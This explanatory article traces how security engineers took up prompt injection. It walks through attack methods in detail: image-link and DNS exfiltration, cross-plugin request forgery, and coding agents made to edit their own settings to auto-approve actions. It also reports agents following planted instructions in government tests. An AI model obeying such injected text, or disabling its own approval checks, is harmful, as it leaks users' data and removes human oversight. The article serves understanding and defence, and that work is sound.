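# How security engineers moved into prompt injection and AI application security

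## Prompt injection and the security professions that took it up

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Text from an untrusted source enters the same input as a developer's or user's instructions, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction too. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Since then, people who used to look for flaws in websites, phone apps and company networks have made the attack part of their work. They came mostly from application security, penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty hunting, all of which long predate chatbots. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, a separate academic field, had already spent years studying attacks on learned models.

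### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, adds it to the text, and predicts again. A product built on such a model therefore has to put everything the model needs into one stretch of text. The developer's instructions usually come first, hidden from the user, and might tell the model to answer questions about train times, be polite, and not discuss competitors. The user's request follows, and then whatever the product has fetched to help with the answer, such as a web page, an email or passages from a company's files.

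Developers can label these parts, and AI companies train models to give the developer's part more weight, but the labels are still tokens in the same stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that the model has no built-in category of "data" or "instruction" and only predicts the next token.

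A translation app is the usual harmless example. The developer writes a one-sentence request to translate from English into French, and the app adds the user's text to the end and sends the result to the model. This works well for most inputs. But if the user types a request to forget the translation and write a poem in Spanish about a pirate, the model receives two requests in a row, with no reliable sign that the second is only text to translate. It may well return the poem, even though the app's code ran as written and nobody broke into a server.

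Warning the model in advance does not reliably help. In one of the 2022 examples that Willison reproduced, the prompt warned GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, that the text to translate might contain directions meant to trick it, and said to ignore them. GPT-3 followed the directions in the text anyway.

### Who attacks whom

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the developer's product, as in the translation app. The damage is often slight, because a user who makes the app write a pirate poem instead of a translation mainly affects their own output.

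In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model retrieves. The attacker doesn't need access to the product, and the victim is usually someone using it in good faith. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score job applications. An applicant adds a line to their CV, hidden from human readers, instructing the system to approve them for interview. The recruiter gets a corrupted score despite having typed nothing unusual.

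Prompt injection can even happen by accident. In *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts, Willison (2025) describes a developer who was trying out a question-answering bot on the documentation of one of Willison's tools. When asked for the meaning of life, the bot replied as a witty gerbil. Its search step always returned the closest passages, however poor the match, and the closest one here was a usage example in the release notes that asked a model to pretend to be a gerbil. The model received that passage along with the question and followed its instruction.

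A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user tries to make a model produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is working against the rules of the company that trained the model, and the attack doesn't require another developer, a retrieved document or a third party. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by whether trusted and untrusted text have been joined together.

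OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It is an entry in the list of risks kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists many security teams work from. The two overlap in practice. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, so a user who overrides those instructions by injection has also jailbroken the product. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat some defences against injection.

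Willison's distinction is still the more useful one for anybody who has to buy or build a defence. In his example, a detector trained on known jailbreaks may stop a user from getting a napalm recipe out of a model but let through an email with a request for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. That email is harmful only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can do, not because its text is offensive or dangerous.

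### When the model can act

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or running code. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, naming the tool and what to do with it. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request, typically with the user's own logins, and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing the next step.

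A user might ask an assistant that can read and send their email to summarize the five latest messages. The program fetches them, and one, from a stranger, contains a request to forward the rest of the inbox to an outside address. If the model treats that request as part of its task, it produces a call to the email tool, and the program sends the messages. On the mail server, this looks like the user forwarding mail. Security specialists call the result exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker controls.

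Such attacks are generally called agent hijacking, which means using prompt injection to make an agent act for the attacker with the user's permissions. The potential damage depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. Willison has a narrower test for data theft, which becomes possible once a system can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. He concedes that the test leaves out other kinds of damage, since an agent that can delete files can do harm without an outside channel.

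Government testers have simulated several of these outcomes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Its staff gave an agent a simulated workplace and planted instructions in the material it would read. The instructions were to download and run an unknown program, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed each kind of instruction.

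Other models had the same weakness. In a later public contest, more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they succeeded at least once against every model. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the organiser's own account, adds that the contest tested whether attackers could do this without the user noticing. Participants made a very large number of attempts, so the result shows that a patient attacker could find a way to hijack each model, but not how likely an attack is on a given day.

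### The trades

Prompt injection is an attack on applications more than on models, and software companies already employed people to attack and protect applications.

Application security is the work of finding, fixing and preventing security flaws in software products. Application-security engineers are normally salaried employees of the company that makes the product. They spend a typical week reading the designs of unreleased features, reviewing code that affects logins or payments, separating real flaws from false alarms in the output of scanning tools, and negotiating with developers over what has to be fixed before release. Much of the reviewing concerns trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component and needs to be checked.

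Penetration testers are hired to break into clients' systems, and most work for consultancies. The client names the systems, dates and rules for a test, which often lasts a week or two. The tester maps the target, tries to get in, shows how far an intruder could go and then writes a report, which takes longer than outsiders tend to expect. The client pays a fixed fee or a day rate. Testers at consultancies draw a salary, while freelancers bill the client directly.

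A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, penetration testers actively look for vulnerabilities in a computer system, while a red team starts by modelling an adversary. In practice, red teams run longer campaigns with a particular goal, such as reaching the payroll database, and may send phishing emails to staff or try to talk their way into the building. The campaign also tests whether the defenders notice. Large companies and government agencies employ their own red teams, and others hire them from the consultancies that sell penetration tests.

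Bug-bounty hunters have no employer for this work. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities within a stated scope, and anyone who accepts the rules can usually take part. Hunters choose their own targets and hours. In a week, they might test one product for several days without finding anything, then report a flaw and wait while the company's staff try to reproduce it. Payment generally rises with severity, and the second person to report the same flaw typically gets nothing. Income is therefore uneven, and many hunters hold a day job in one of the other trades.

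### "Red teaming" and what it means for AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. By the 1960s the American military was using "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play the attacker against classified systems. Such groups were also called "tiger teams" early on. According to the paper, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red team" unless they had a background in the military or cybersecurity.

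The term "AI red teaming" then spread quickly and its meaning loosened. Broadly, it now means structured adversarial testing of AI systems for security flaws, harmful output or both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a similar definition, which included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as vulnerabilities. The same job title can therefore cover someone who tries to steal emails through an agent and someone who tries to get a chatbot to insult somebody, although the two may need quite different skills.

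Feffer and colleagues compared six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exercises had different purposes and gave testers access to different things. Some used selected experts, some used crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and some used other language models. Crowd testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to provoke. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the findings. Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a loose term for useful work, but think that offering it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They also acknowledge that six cases drawn from what companies chose to disclose cannot show what those companies did in private.

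Majumdar and colleagues object instead that AI red teams test the model but neglect the system around it, and that they start too late, after the product is built. They want red teams to question a project from its conception to its retirement, with lawyers and managers taking part as well as engineers. That is a lot to ask of any team, but for prompt injection it is hard to fault their narrower point about testing the whole system. The harm a hijacked email assistant can do depends on which tools it can use and whose mail it reads, and a tester who only looks at the model's answers in a chat window will see neither.

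### The field that was already there

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them, and the field is older than chatbots. Its researchers work mostly in universities and research laboratories, on salaries and grants, and publish papers rather than the client reports that penetration testers write. The researchers commonly measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal.

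Three families of attack made up much of the field before generative AI. Evasion attacks alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, for instance by changing an image in ways a person would hardly notice. Poisoning attacks tamper with the data a model learns from. Privacy attacks try to recover information about the training data or the model itself by querying the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), a report for NIST, set out a common vocabulary for these attacks. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policy documents, the report also covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. In a talk about the report, Vassilev said that a single preprint server had received more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

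Some of that research had dealt with text before prompt injection had a name. In his first post, Willison cited earlier work on "universal adversarial triggers", short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a particular prediction whatever input they are attached to. A trigger need not read as an instruction or make sense to a person. The researchers who found these triggers were looking for a weakness in a model's predictions, not in applications that handle email or serve customers.

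## Who found the problem first, and how security specialists arrived

Preamble, a small start-up, privately sent OpenAI the earliest documented report of prompt injection in May 2022. The flaw became widely known four months later, when data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter and Willison named it the next day. The red-team leaders and bug-bounty hunters who later became known for this work published on it from 2023 onwards, though some security people were paying attention well before that.

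### Preamble's private report

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and proposals for reducing the risk on 19 May. It kept this correspondence private until 22 September. Security researchers call this practice responsible disclosure, which means telling the vendor about a flaw first and withholding the details while the vendor works on a fix.

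Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's co-founder and chief executive, describes the early tests in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). In one, his team gave GPT-3 a list of sentences to mark as true or false, then added a line asking it to drop that task and mark a sentence about a banana as false. GPT-3 did so. In a patent application, McHugh named the flaw "command injection" after an older attack in which text typed into a program runs as a command on the computer.

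The May date rests mainly on Preamble's own account and the picture of the email that it published. Preamble sells protection against prompt injection and holds a patent on a defence, so it has a commercial interest in having been first. The evidence that it was ahead of Goodside is better. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) described the flaw and mentioned a report to OpenAI. The preprint is dated 5 September, six days before Goodside's examples, and its submission history lists a single version, so the mention of the report wasn't added later. This doesn't prove the May date, but it makes Preamble's account fairly easy to believe.

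Hezekiah Branch, an engineering researcher at Tufts University, designed the preprint's experiments and drafted the text, while seven people at Preamble supplied the idea. Branch wrote 40 classification tasks and compared each model's answer before and after adding a request to ignore the task and give a different answer. The attack succeeded in 42.5 per cent of cases against BERT, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, and in 67.5 per cent against each of two models related to BERT. All three models fill in a missing word and were not trained to follow instructions, so in some of the successes the model may only have copied a word the attacker had placed nearby. Much of the paper is about whether standard measures of text similarity would detect the changed answers. That is a typical concern of adversarial machine learning, whereas the email to OpenAI followed the customs of computer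 security.

Preamble's founders came from both sides too. McHugh is a US Air Force veteran with a career in cybersecurity, and his doctoral work dealt with keeping language models from writing phishing emails. Jonathan Cefalu, whom Preamble's *About Us* credits with the discovery, studied computer science and sold an augmented-reality start-up to Snapchat in 2014. He also founded a company that develops secure machine-learning systems, according to his Embedded Vision Summit speaker biography, *Jonathan Cefalu*. Security people therefore did not learn of the flaw only from outsiders, since at least one of them was at the company that first reported it, although he was not a typical penetration tester.

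### A data scientist and a web developer

Goodside posted his examples on 11 September 2022, according to Willison's post of the 12th, which dates them to "yesterday". The AI Incident Database's copy of the tweet is dated 12 September, probably because of a time zone difference. The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) identified Goodside as a data scientist at Copy.ai, whose software writes marketing text. He had previously been a data scientist at the dating companies OkCupid and Grindr, according to his biography at Scale AI, his later employer.

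He had prepared mostly through play. In an interview for Semafor's *What does an AI prompt engineer actually do*, Goodside recalled starting in 2021 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3. Players soon discovered that they could raise their score by typing a request for 20,000 points, which the designers hadn't anticipated. In 2022 he wondered how long a set of instructions GPT-3 could follow, and found that it could handle a full page, although OpenAI had trained it on short requests. Somebody who spends months on such questions gets a feel for which piece of text the model will act on, a skill that no security course taught in 2022.

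Willison, a programmer, brought different knowledge. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, introduces him as a co-creator of Django, a widely used web framework, and the founder of Datasette, a tool for publishing data. Anyone who builds websites has to learn about SQL injection. If a site looks up a visitor's record by pasting the name they typed directly into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead and make the database run it. Willison noticed that developers were pasting together GPT-3 prompts in the same way. He had also been experimenting with prompts that turned English questions into database queries, so he could easily imagine a model's output doing some damage.

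The comparison with SQL injection put Goodside's trick into terms that application-security engineers already used every day. But people didn't need to be specialists to use the trick. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and ordinary Twitter users soon made it threaten people and take the blame for the Challenger disaster. The Register reported that the owners took the bot down.

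### The first reactions from security

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer whose blog many security professionals read, linked to the news that month. In Schneier (2022), *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems*, he called it an interesting attack that he "had not previously considered". His readers quickly connected it to older problems. One commenter compared it to macros in Microsoft Word, small programs that run from inside a document. Another, Clive Robinson, traced it to two problems that engineers had known since the 1960s. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and data can always imitate a control signal that travels in the same channel. Cefalu then commented too, claiming the discovery and telling Robinson that he was entirely right.

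Not everyone who recognised the flaw was worried about it. A reader of Hackaday, a site for hardware and software hobbyists, argued that prompt injection was much less serious than SQL injection. The reader wrote that an attack on a database can reach every customer's data, whereas prompt injection affected only the session of the person typing. That was a fair assessment for most GPT-3 products in 2022.

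By the end of 2022, people in both security and machine learning had published on prompt injection. Jose Selvi, of the security consultancy NCC Group, explained the attack to other security specialists in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (5 December 2022), and credited Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first publication. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, studied two versions of the attack. In goal hijacking the attacker replaces the model's task, and in prompt leaking the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro treated both as failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their makers intend, and called their framework for testing attacks an alignment framework.

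The Hackaday reader's objection became much weaker in February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and co-authors, described indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker plants instructions in content that is retrieved during someone else's session. The paper's full title refers to compromising "real-world" applications, which is the concern of application security. Greshake and his team presented the work that year at Black Hat, one of the security industry's main conferences, in a talk that described it as the arrival of AI malware. Willison called the accompanying paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen.

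### Who else was trying to break language models

Dated posts identify only the people who became well known. For a wider view, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. They first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking and similar attacks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviews ran to nearly 27 hours of video, and many interviewees attacked a model live on screen.

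Of the 25 entries in the list of participants' jobs, only "penetration tester" is explicitly a security job. The list also includes professors, research scientists, software developers, a machine-learning engineer, a start-up founder, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

They also had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and four prompt injection, while others called it "alchemy", "scrying" or "spellcasting". One participant used "AI red teaming" for the manual work but thought it "different in spirit" from red teaming in cybersecurity. Many gave curiosity or play as their main motive. Inie and colleagues point out that earlier kinds of hacking usually required technical knowledge, while anybody with a browser could attack a language model in plain English.

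The study's job list does not prove that outsiders came first and security people later. The interviews began almost three months after Goodside's tweet and seven months after Preamble's email. Recruitment started from people who posted in public, so it would have been hard to find consultants testing clients' products under confidentiality agreements, or anyone who had reported a flaw privately and said nothing more.

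Job titles are also a poor guide to the work. To protect their interviewees, Inie and colleagues listed job titles and employers separately. One employer was Robust Intelligence, a company that sold security for AI models, and a "research scientist" there may well have spent all day on attacks. The study also covers attempts to make models misbehave in general, and much of that was jailbreaking. The interviews do show that the visible community was small and mixed, and that few of its members described themselves as security professionals. Inie and colleagues mostly refuse to count opinions in a sample like theirs, and counts of their interviewees' jobs should be treated with the same caution.

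### Johann Rehberger

Johann Rehberger had worked in security for more than a decade when Goodside posted his examples. He started at Microsoft as a development consultant, according to Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory*, and later created and led a red team in Azure Data, part of the company's cloud business. He then built a red team at Uber and later directed the one at the games company Electronic Arts. His biography in Black Hat's *SpAIware & More* (2025) also lists a master's degree in computer security, a book on red-team strategy and time teaching ethical hacking at the University of Washington.

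He had little formal education in AI. In *Getting the hang of machine learning*, a 2020 post on his blog Embrace The Red, he recalled taking some college classes on AI and fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth. His one project in the field had been a simulator for a self-parking car, which he built in Matlab in 2003. He said he had "zero practical experience" of machine learning, and none of the software people used for it in 2020 had existed when he was a student.

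So in 2020 he taught himself machine learning by building Husky AI, a website that tells visitors whether a picture they upload contains a husky. Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks* describes the site as a playground for learning the subject and practising attacks. As he recounts in *Husky AI*, he first wrote a neural network in Python without the usual libraries, including backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each of the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. He then trained a proper model and put it behind a web page.

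Then, as a red teamer does with any new system, he looked for ways to attack it. In *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he diagrammed the system's parts and used the diagram to look for possible attacks, with the same Microsoft tool he used for ordinary software. He first tried a perturbation attack, a form of evasion, on images. He explained it as a kind of fuzzing, an old technique that tests a program by giving it large numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Other posts covered images produced by a second neural network, and whether the system's logs could prove who had done what.

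Rehberger's blog index lists a post from August 2021 on Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for attacking models, and one from 28 August 2022, two weeks before Goodside's tweet, on hiding a backdoor in a file format that Python programmers use to store models. By then he had studied machine learning in his own way for about two years, mostly on image classifiers. He knew how to train a small model and several ways to attack one, but he had far less experience than someone who trains language models for a living.

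When he spoke about *Prompt Injections in the Wild* (2023) at a security conference that August, his slides began with a 2014 paper on adversarial examples, then explained what a language model is. The two years had evidently helped him approach the subject. He later found ways to steal data through many well-known chatbots and assistants, and by 2026 Willison was calling him one of the most credible prompt injection researchers.

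### Joseph Thacker

Joseph Thacker, who hacks under the name rez0, came from bug bounties. On his website, he describes himself as a full-time bounty hunter, AI red teamer and adviser to start-ups, and says he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. He doesn't say there when he went full-time, so it is hard to tell whether AI work helped him make the change or came after it.

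Thacker's *All things AI*, an index of his posts, begins on 29 September 2022 with a guide to making AI art. A post on using ChatGPT for hacking followed in February 2023, and his first on prompt injection appeared on 19 April. He used these systems for fun, and then as tools for his existing job, before he wrote about attacking them. Nothing in the titles suggests that he had built or trained a model first, as Rehberger had, but the list may not reflect everything he studied.

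In August 2023 Thacker attended the AI Village, the section of the DEF CON hacker convention devoted to AI, and was struck by how confused people were about prompt injection. They wanted to know how serious it was, what an attacker could do with it and how to prevent it, according to a tweet that the grugq (2023), a security writer, reproduced in his newsletter. Thacker responded with *PIPE* (2023), the Prompt Injection Primer for Engineers. In the post announcing it, *Bringing clarity to questions about Prompt Injection Security*, he complained that everyone loved talking about the attack but its real impact on an application was often hard to understand.

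According to the primer, engineers can decide whether to worry by asking whether untrusted input can reach the model and whether the application has functions that could do harm. Bounty hunters ask much the same questions about a form on a website, and answering them requires no knowledge of how models learn. That was an advantage for the engineers Thacker was writing for, most of whom would never train a model.

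He and Rehberger had different preparation but worked on the same targets. In the slides for *New Important Instructions*, a talk from late 2023, Rehberger thanked Thacker and Greshake for working with him on attacks against the extensions of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Others moved into the field more directly. *Defending against prompt injection*, a blog post from May 2023, was written by someone who was mainly a penetration tester and had dabbled in machine learning as a hobby since 2016. The post credits Willison and LiveOverflow, who makes videos about hacking, with getting the tester started, so Willison's explanation had reached the tester within eight months.

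### Did plugins and browsing bring them in?

One explanation for the timing is that security specialists arrived in large numbers once models gained plugins, web browsing and access to private data. In McHugh's version of this account, the models of 2022 had no tools, memory or internet access, so an attacker could get little more than some prohibited text or a wrong classification. Browsing and plugins arrived in 2023, followed by agents that run programs and read company files. McHugh writes that his company was "too early for most" because the public took years to see what the flaw meant.

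There is a good case for this. It agrees with what the Hackaday reader wrote in 2022, before anyone had a theory to defend, and with both halves of Thacker's test, since a chatbot without tools has few functions that could do harm. It also fits the targets Rehberger and Thacker chose. They spent their time on extensions and data theft, and very little of that work would have been possible against a translation app.

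This account is less accurate about who came first, because several people arrived before the plugins. Rehberger was attacking machine-learning systems in 2020, when almost nobody had connected a language model to other systems. McHugh himself was working on the flaw in May 2022. Schneier's readers understood it that September, Selvi published in December, and Inie and colleagues had found their penetration tester by the following January.

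Dates alone can't separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of wide access to language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only months before the new features, and let anyone try attacking a language model for free. Thacker's posts suggest that he first used it to help with his own hacking, which would have happened with or without plugins. McHugh also sells protection for systems with tools, so he benefits from the claim that every new tool multiplies the danger, whether or not it is correct.

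The words "in numbers" are the weakest part of the claim, because nobody has counted the security specialists who worked on prompt injection in each month of 2022 and 2023. Counting conference speakers by profession, or bounty reports by date and type, would be a reasonable start. Most likely, a smaller group came early out of curiosity, and tools and private data later gave security specialists a reason to stay and determined what they attacked.

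## How offensive-security skills turned injected text into working attacks

Goodside made GPT-3 abandon its task in September 2022 without harming anyone. Offensive-security specialists would treat that as a starting point. They would still need a way to put text in front of a model that somebody else is using, something there worth stealing or changing, and a way to get the data out or make the change. Security specialists worked mostly on these problems after 2022.

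In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's AI red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the harm that could follow in the product's real setting, then work backwards to the paths an attacker could take. The same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a flaw could do far more damage. For each attack, the team records the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises mail. The summary then includes a malicious link, and the impact depends on what happens when the victim clicks it.

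In his guide to hacking AI applications, Thacker uses the two questions from his primer, about untrusted input and harmful functions, to rate how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do. In one example, a model reads a company's server logs and opens a ticket for its staff whenever it finds an error. An outsider is unlikely to be able to cause an error whose log entry contains the injected text, but doing so would let them create tickets inside the company. Every new feature can change the likelihood or the damage, even one that few developers would think of as a tool, such as the ability to show a picture.

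### An image link in Bing Chat

Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023. With the user's permission, the chatbot could read the web page open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Rehberger found a way to steal data through the chatbot, and he describes the attack in Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2023.

The attacker needs to get text onto a page the victim will visit, and a user comment or an advertisement is enough. When the victim opens the page and asks Bing Chat a question, the product passes the page's text, including the attacker's, to the model.

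The model has access to the rest of the page and the conversation so far. In Rehberger's demonstration, there was a secret further down the same page. If a page requires a login, the model might be able to read content that the attacker could not open.

An image link can carry data out of a chat. Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into bold text, lists and images. To show an image, the model writes its web address, and the browser automatically fetches the picture from that address. The address can also carry extra text at the end. Rehberger's injected text asked the model to write an image link to his own server and to add a short, encoded summary of the page and the conversation. When the browser requested the image, it sent the summary to his server, whether or not there was an image there.

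**What harm follows.** The attacker can read the secret in the server's records. The victim has only asked a chatbot about a web page.

Rehberger also had the model wait two turns before writing the link, to show that the injected text still controlled the chat after the first answer. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* describes an earlier attack on the same product, in which planted text turned the chatbot into a "social engineer" that sought out the user's personal information. Rehberger's image link took what was already on the screen, so the attacker did not have to rely on the user to reveal more.

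Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix in place. The only part of the fix he could see from outside was a Content Security Policy, a standard web feature that limits where the browser may load a site's content from. Microsoft's policy allowed images from only a few of its own domains. This stops injected text from sending data out through image requests to other domains, but it doesn't prevent the model from obeying a comment on a web page.

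### The same exit in other products

Rehberger came across the flaw in ChatGPT in early April 2023, and he credits Roman Samoilenko with finding it days earlier, at the end of March. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* warned people about copying text from a web page and pasting it into their chats. Finding the flaw required knowing how browsers handle images and seeing that a chatbot's answer had become a web page that a stranger could partly write. It did not require a career in security, since Samoilenko was a software engineer.

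The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Rehberger reported the same problem in Claude on 12 July 2023, and Anthropic closed the report two weeks later, according to Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Users then had to click before Claude would show an image. OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes, he writes in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023).

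OpenAI changed its position that December, when the ChatGPT website began sending each image address to a service that checked whether it was safe. Rehberger examined the check the morning he noticed it, and Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* gives his results. He made a separate image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed. He could still leak a short word one letter at a time, but slowly and with a good chance of being noticed. The iPhone app didn't have the check.

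By June 2024 Willison was keeping a list of products with the same problem, including Google Bard, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and GitHub's Copilot Chat. He added Google AI Studio in August. Each product combined private data, untrusted text and a chat window that loaded images from anywhere.

### What web testers recognised

Rehberger's report would have looked familiar to a web tester. In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts a small program in a page that other people visit, for instance through a comment form. Visitors' browsers run the program as if the site's owner had written it, and it can read whatever the visitor sees on that site. Testers have long used image addresses to send the stolen data out, because browsers load images automatically.

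Cross-site scripting requires an attacker to plant code, whereas the instructions injected into Bing Chat were written in English. Websites defend against cross-site scripting by removing or disarming code in comments, and browsers normally prevent an advertisement in its own frame from reading the page around it. Bing Chat's model received the page as one piece of text, without those divisions, and a filter that looks for code would probably not have removed the injected instructions.

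Cross-site request forgery is another old web attack. A malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a different site where the visitor is logged in, for example to change the email address on their account. The browser attaches the visitor's login details automatically, so the site treats the request as genuine.

Rehberger saw the same pattern when OpenAI let ChatGPT use plugins, which connected it to other companies' services. Text on a web page that one plugin fetched could make ChatGPT call a second plugin. In his demonstration, the text made ChatGPT search for flights through the travel company Expedia. He suggested calling this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery". In his August 2023 slides, he showed an attack using a plugin that had access to the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The injected text made ChatGPT turn the user's private projects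 public without asking the user to confirm, and OpenAI removed the plugin.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its authority. The user gave ChatGPT access to a GitHub account that the outsider has no right to use, and ChatGPT cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following. In request forgery, the deputy is the browser. The concept leads testers to examine what a program is permitted to do and which requests it will accept from people who lack those permissions.

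Thacker separates cases in which prompt injection is itself the vulnerability from cases in which it only delivers a traditional one. For example, if a chatbot's tool for looking up customer records never checks whether a record belongs to the person asking, anyone can get someone else's data by asking for it. Web testers often find this mistake in ordinary sites, and the developer can fix it completely without changing the model.

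### Microsoft's chained operation

Penetration testers rarely get far with a single flaw. They use what they learn from one weakness to exploit the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues report such an operation against an unnamed product.

The team began with reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker finds out how a target is built. They wrote prompts in a language that is scarce in models' training data, which got the system to reveal some of its internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model generate a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script to extract private user data. Each step depended on the one before, since it is hard to write a script that calls internal functions without knowing they exist.

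The team wrote the injections by hand, whereas much research in adversarial machine learning relies on gradients. Gradients measure how small changes to an input would alter the model's output, and calculating them usually requires full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well or better, especially in combination. They did not publish a step-by-step comparison of the two approaches, and they describe the chained operation in one sentence. That description is good evidence that professional testers work this way, but an outsider can't judge from it how hard the product was to break.

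In another of their cases, a video-processing product that used generative AI ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. A specially made file could make the product's server send requests to other machines inside the network, an attack known as server-side request forgery. The attack didn't involve tricking the model, so a tester who only typed prompts would never have found it.

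### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published his findings on AI agents in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. The index in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which cover 15 named products. Twelve of these are coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. They include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. The other three products are ChatGPT, the general-purpose agent Manus and an Anthropic connector that gives models access to a computer's files. One post covers research agents in general, and the last demonstrates an AI virus.

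In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger recalls that he first thought of such a series two years earlier, when ChatGPT gained plugins. He spent many evenings and weekends on the research and reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities.

*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists the patterns that recurred in the first 15 posts. All the attacks began with untrusted content, such as a web page or a bug report. Many ended with the image link from 2023. By then ChatGPT loaded images only from a list of approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone could rent storage and log incoming requests, so an attacker could collect data there.

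Claude Code leaked data through DNS lookups, a method network testers know well. It asked the user to approve most commands but ran a few harmless-looking ones without asking, including some that look up a domain name's IP address. Such a lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If an attacker owns the domain and the agent adds private data to the front of the name, the lookup delivers that data to the attacker.

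Other attacks targeted the approval step. GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings file, so injected text could make it turn on automatic approval for all its later actions. Amp, another coding agent, had a similar flaw. Security specialists call this privilege escalation, because the attacker uses a small permission to get a larger one. Rehberger calls the general pattern the "AI Kill Chain", in which prompt injection creates a confused deputy that then uses its tools automatically. A person who actually checks each action stops the chain at its last step, so attackers have good reason to look for settings that turn off approval.

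One of the flaws had little to do with language models. Anthropic's file connector was supposed to keep an agent inside certain folders. It checked whether the requested location began with the name of a permitted folder, so a neighbouring folder whose longer name began with the permitted folder's name would also pass. Elad Beber had independently reported the same mistake.

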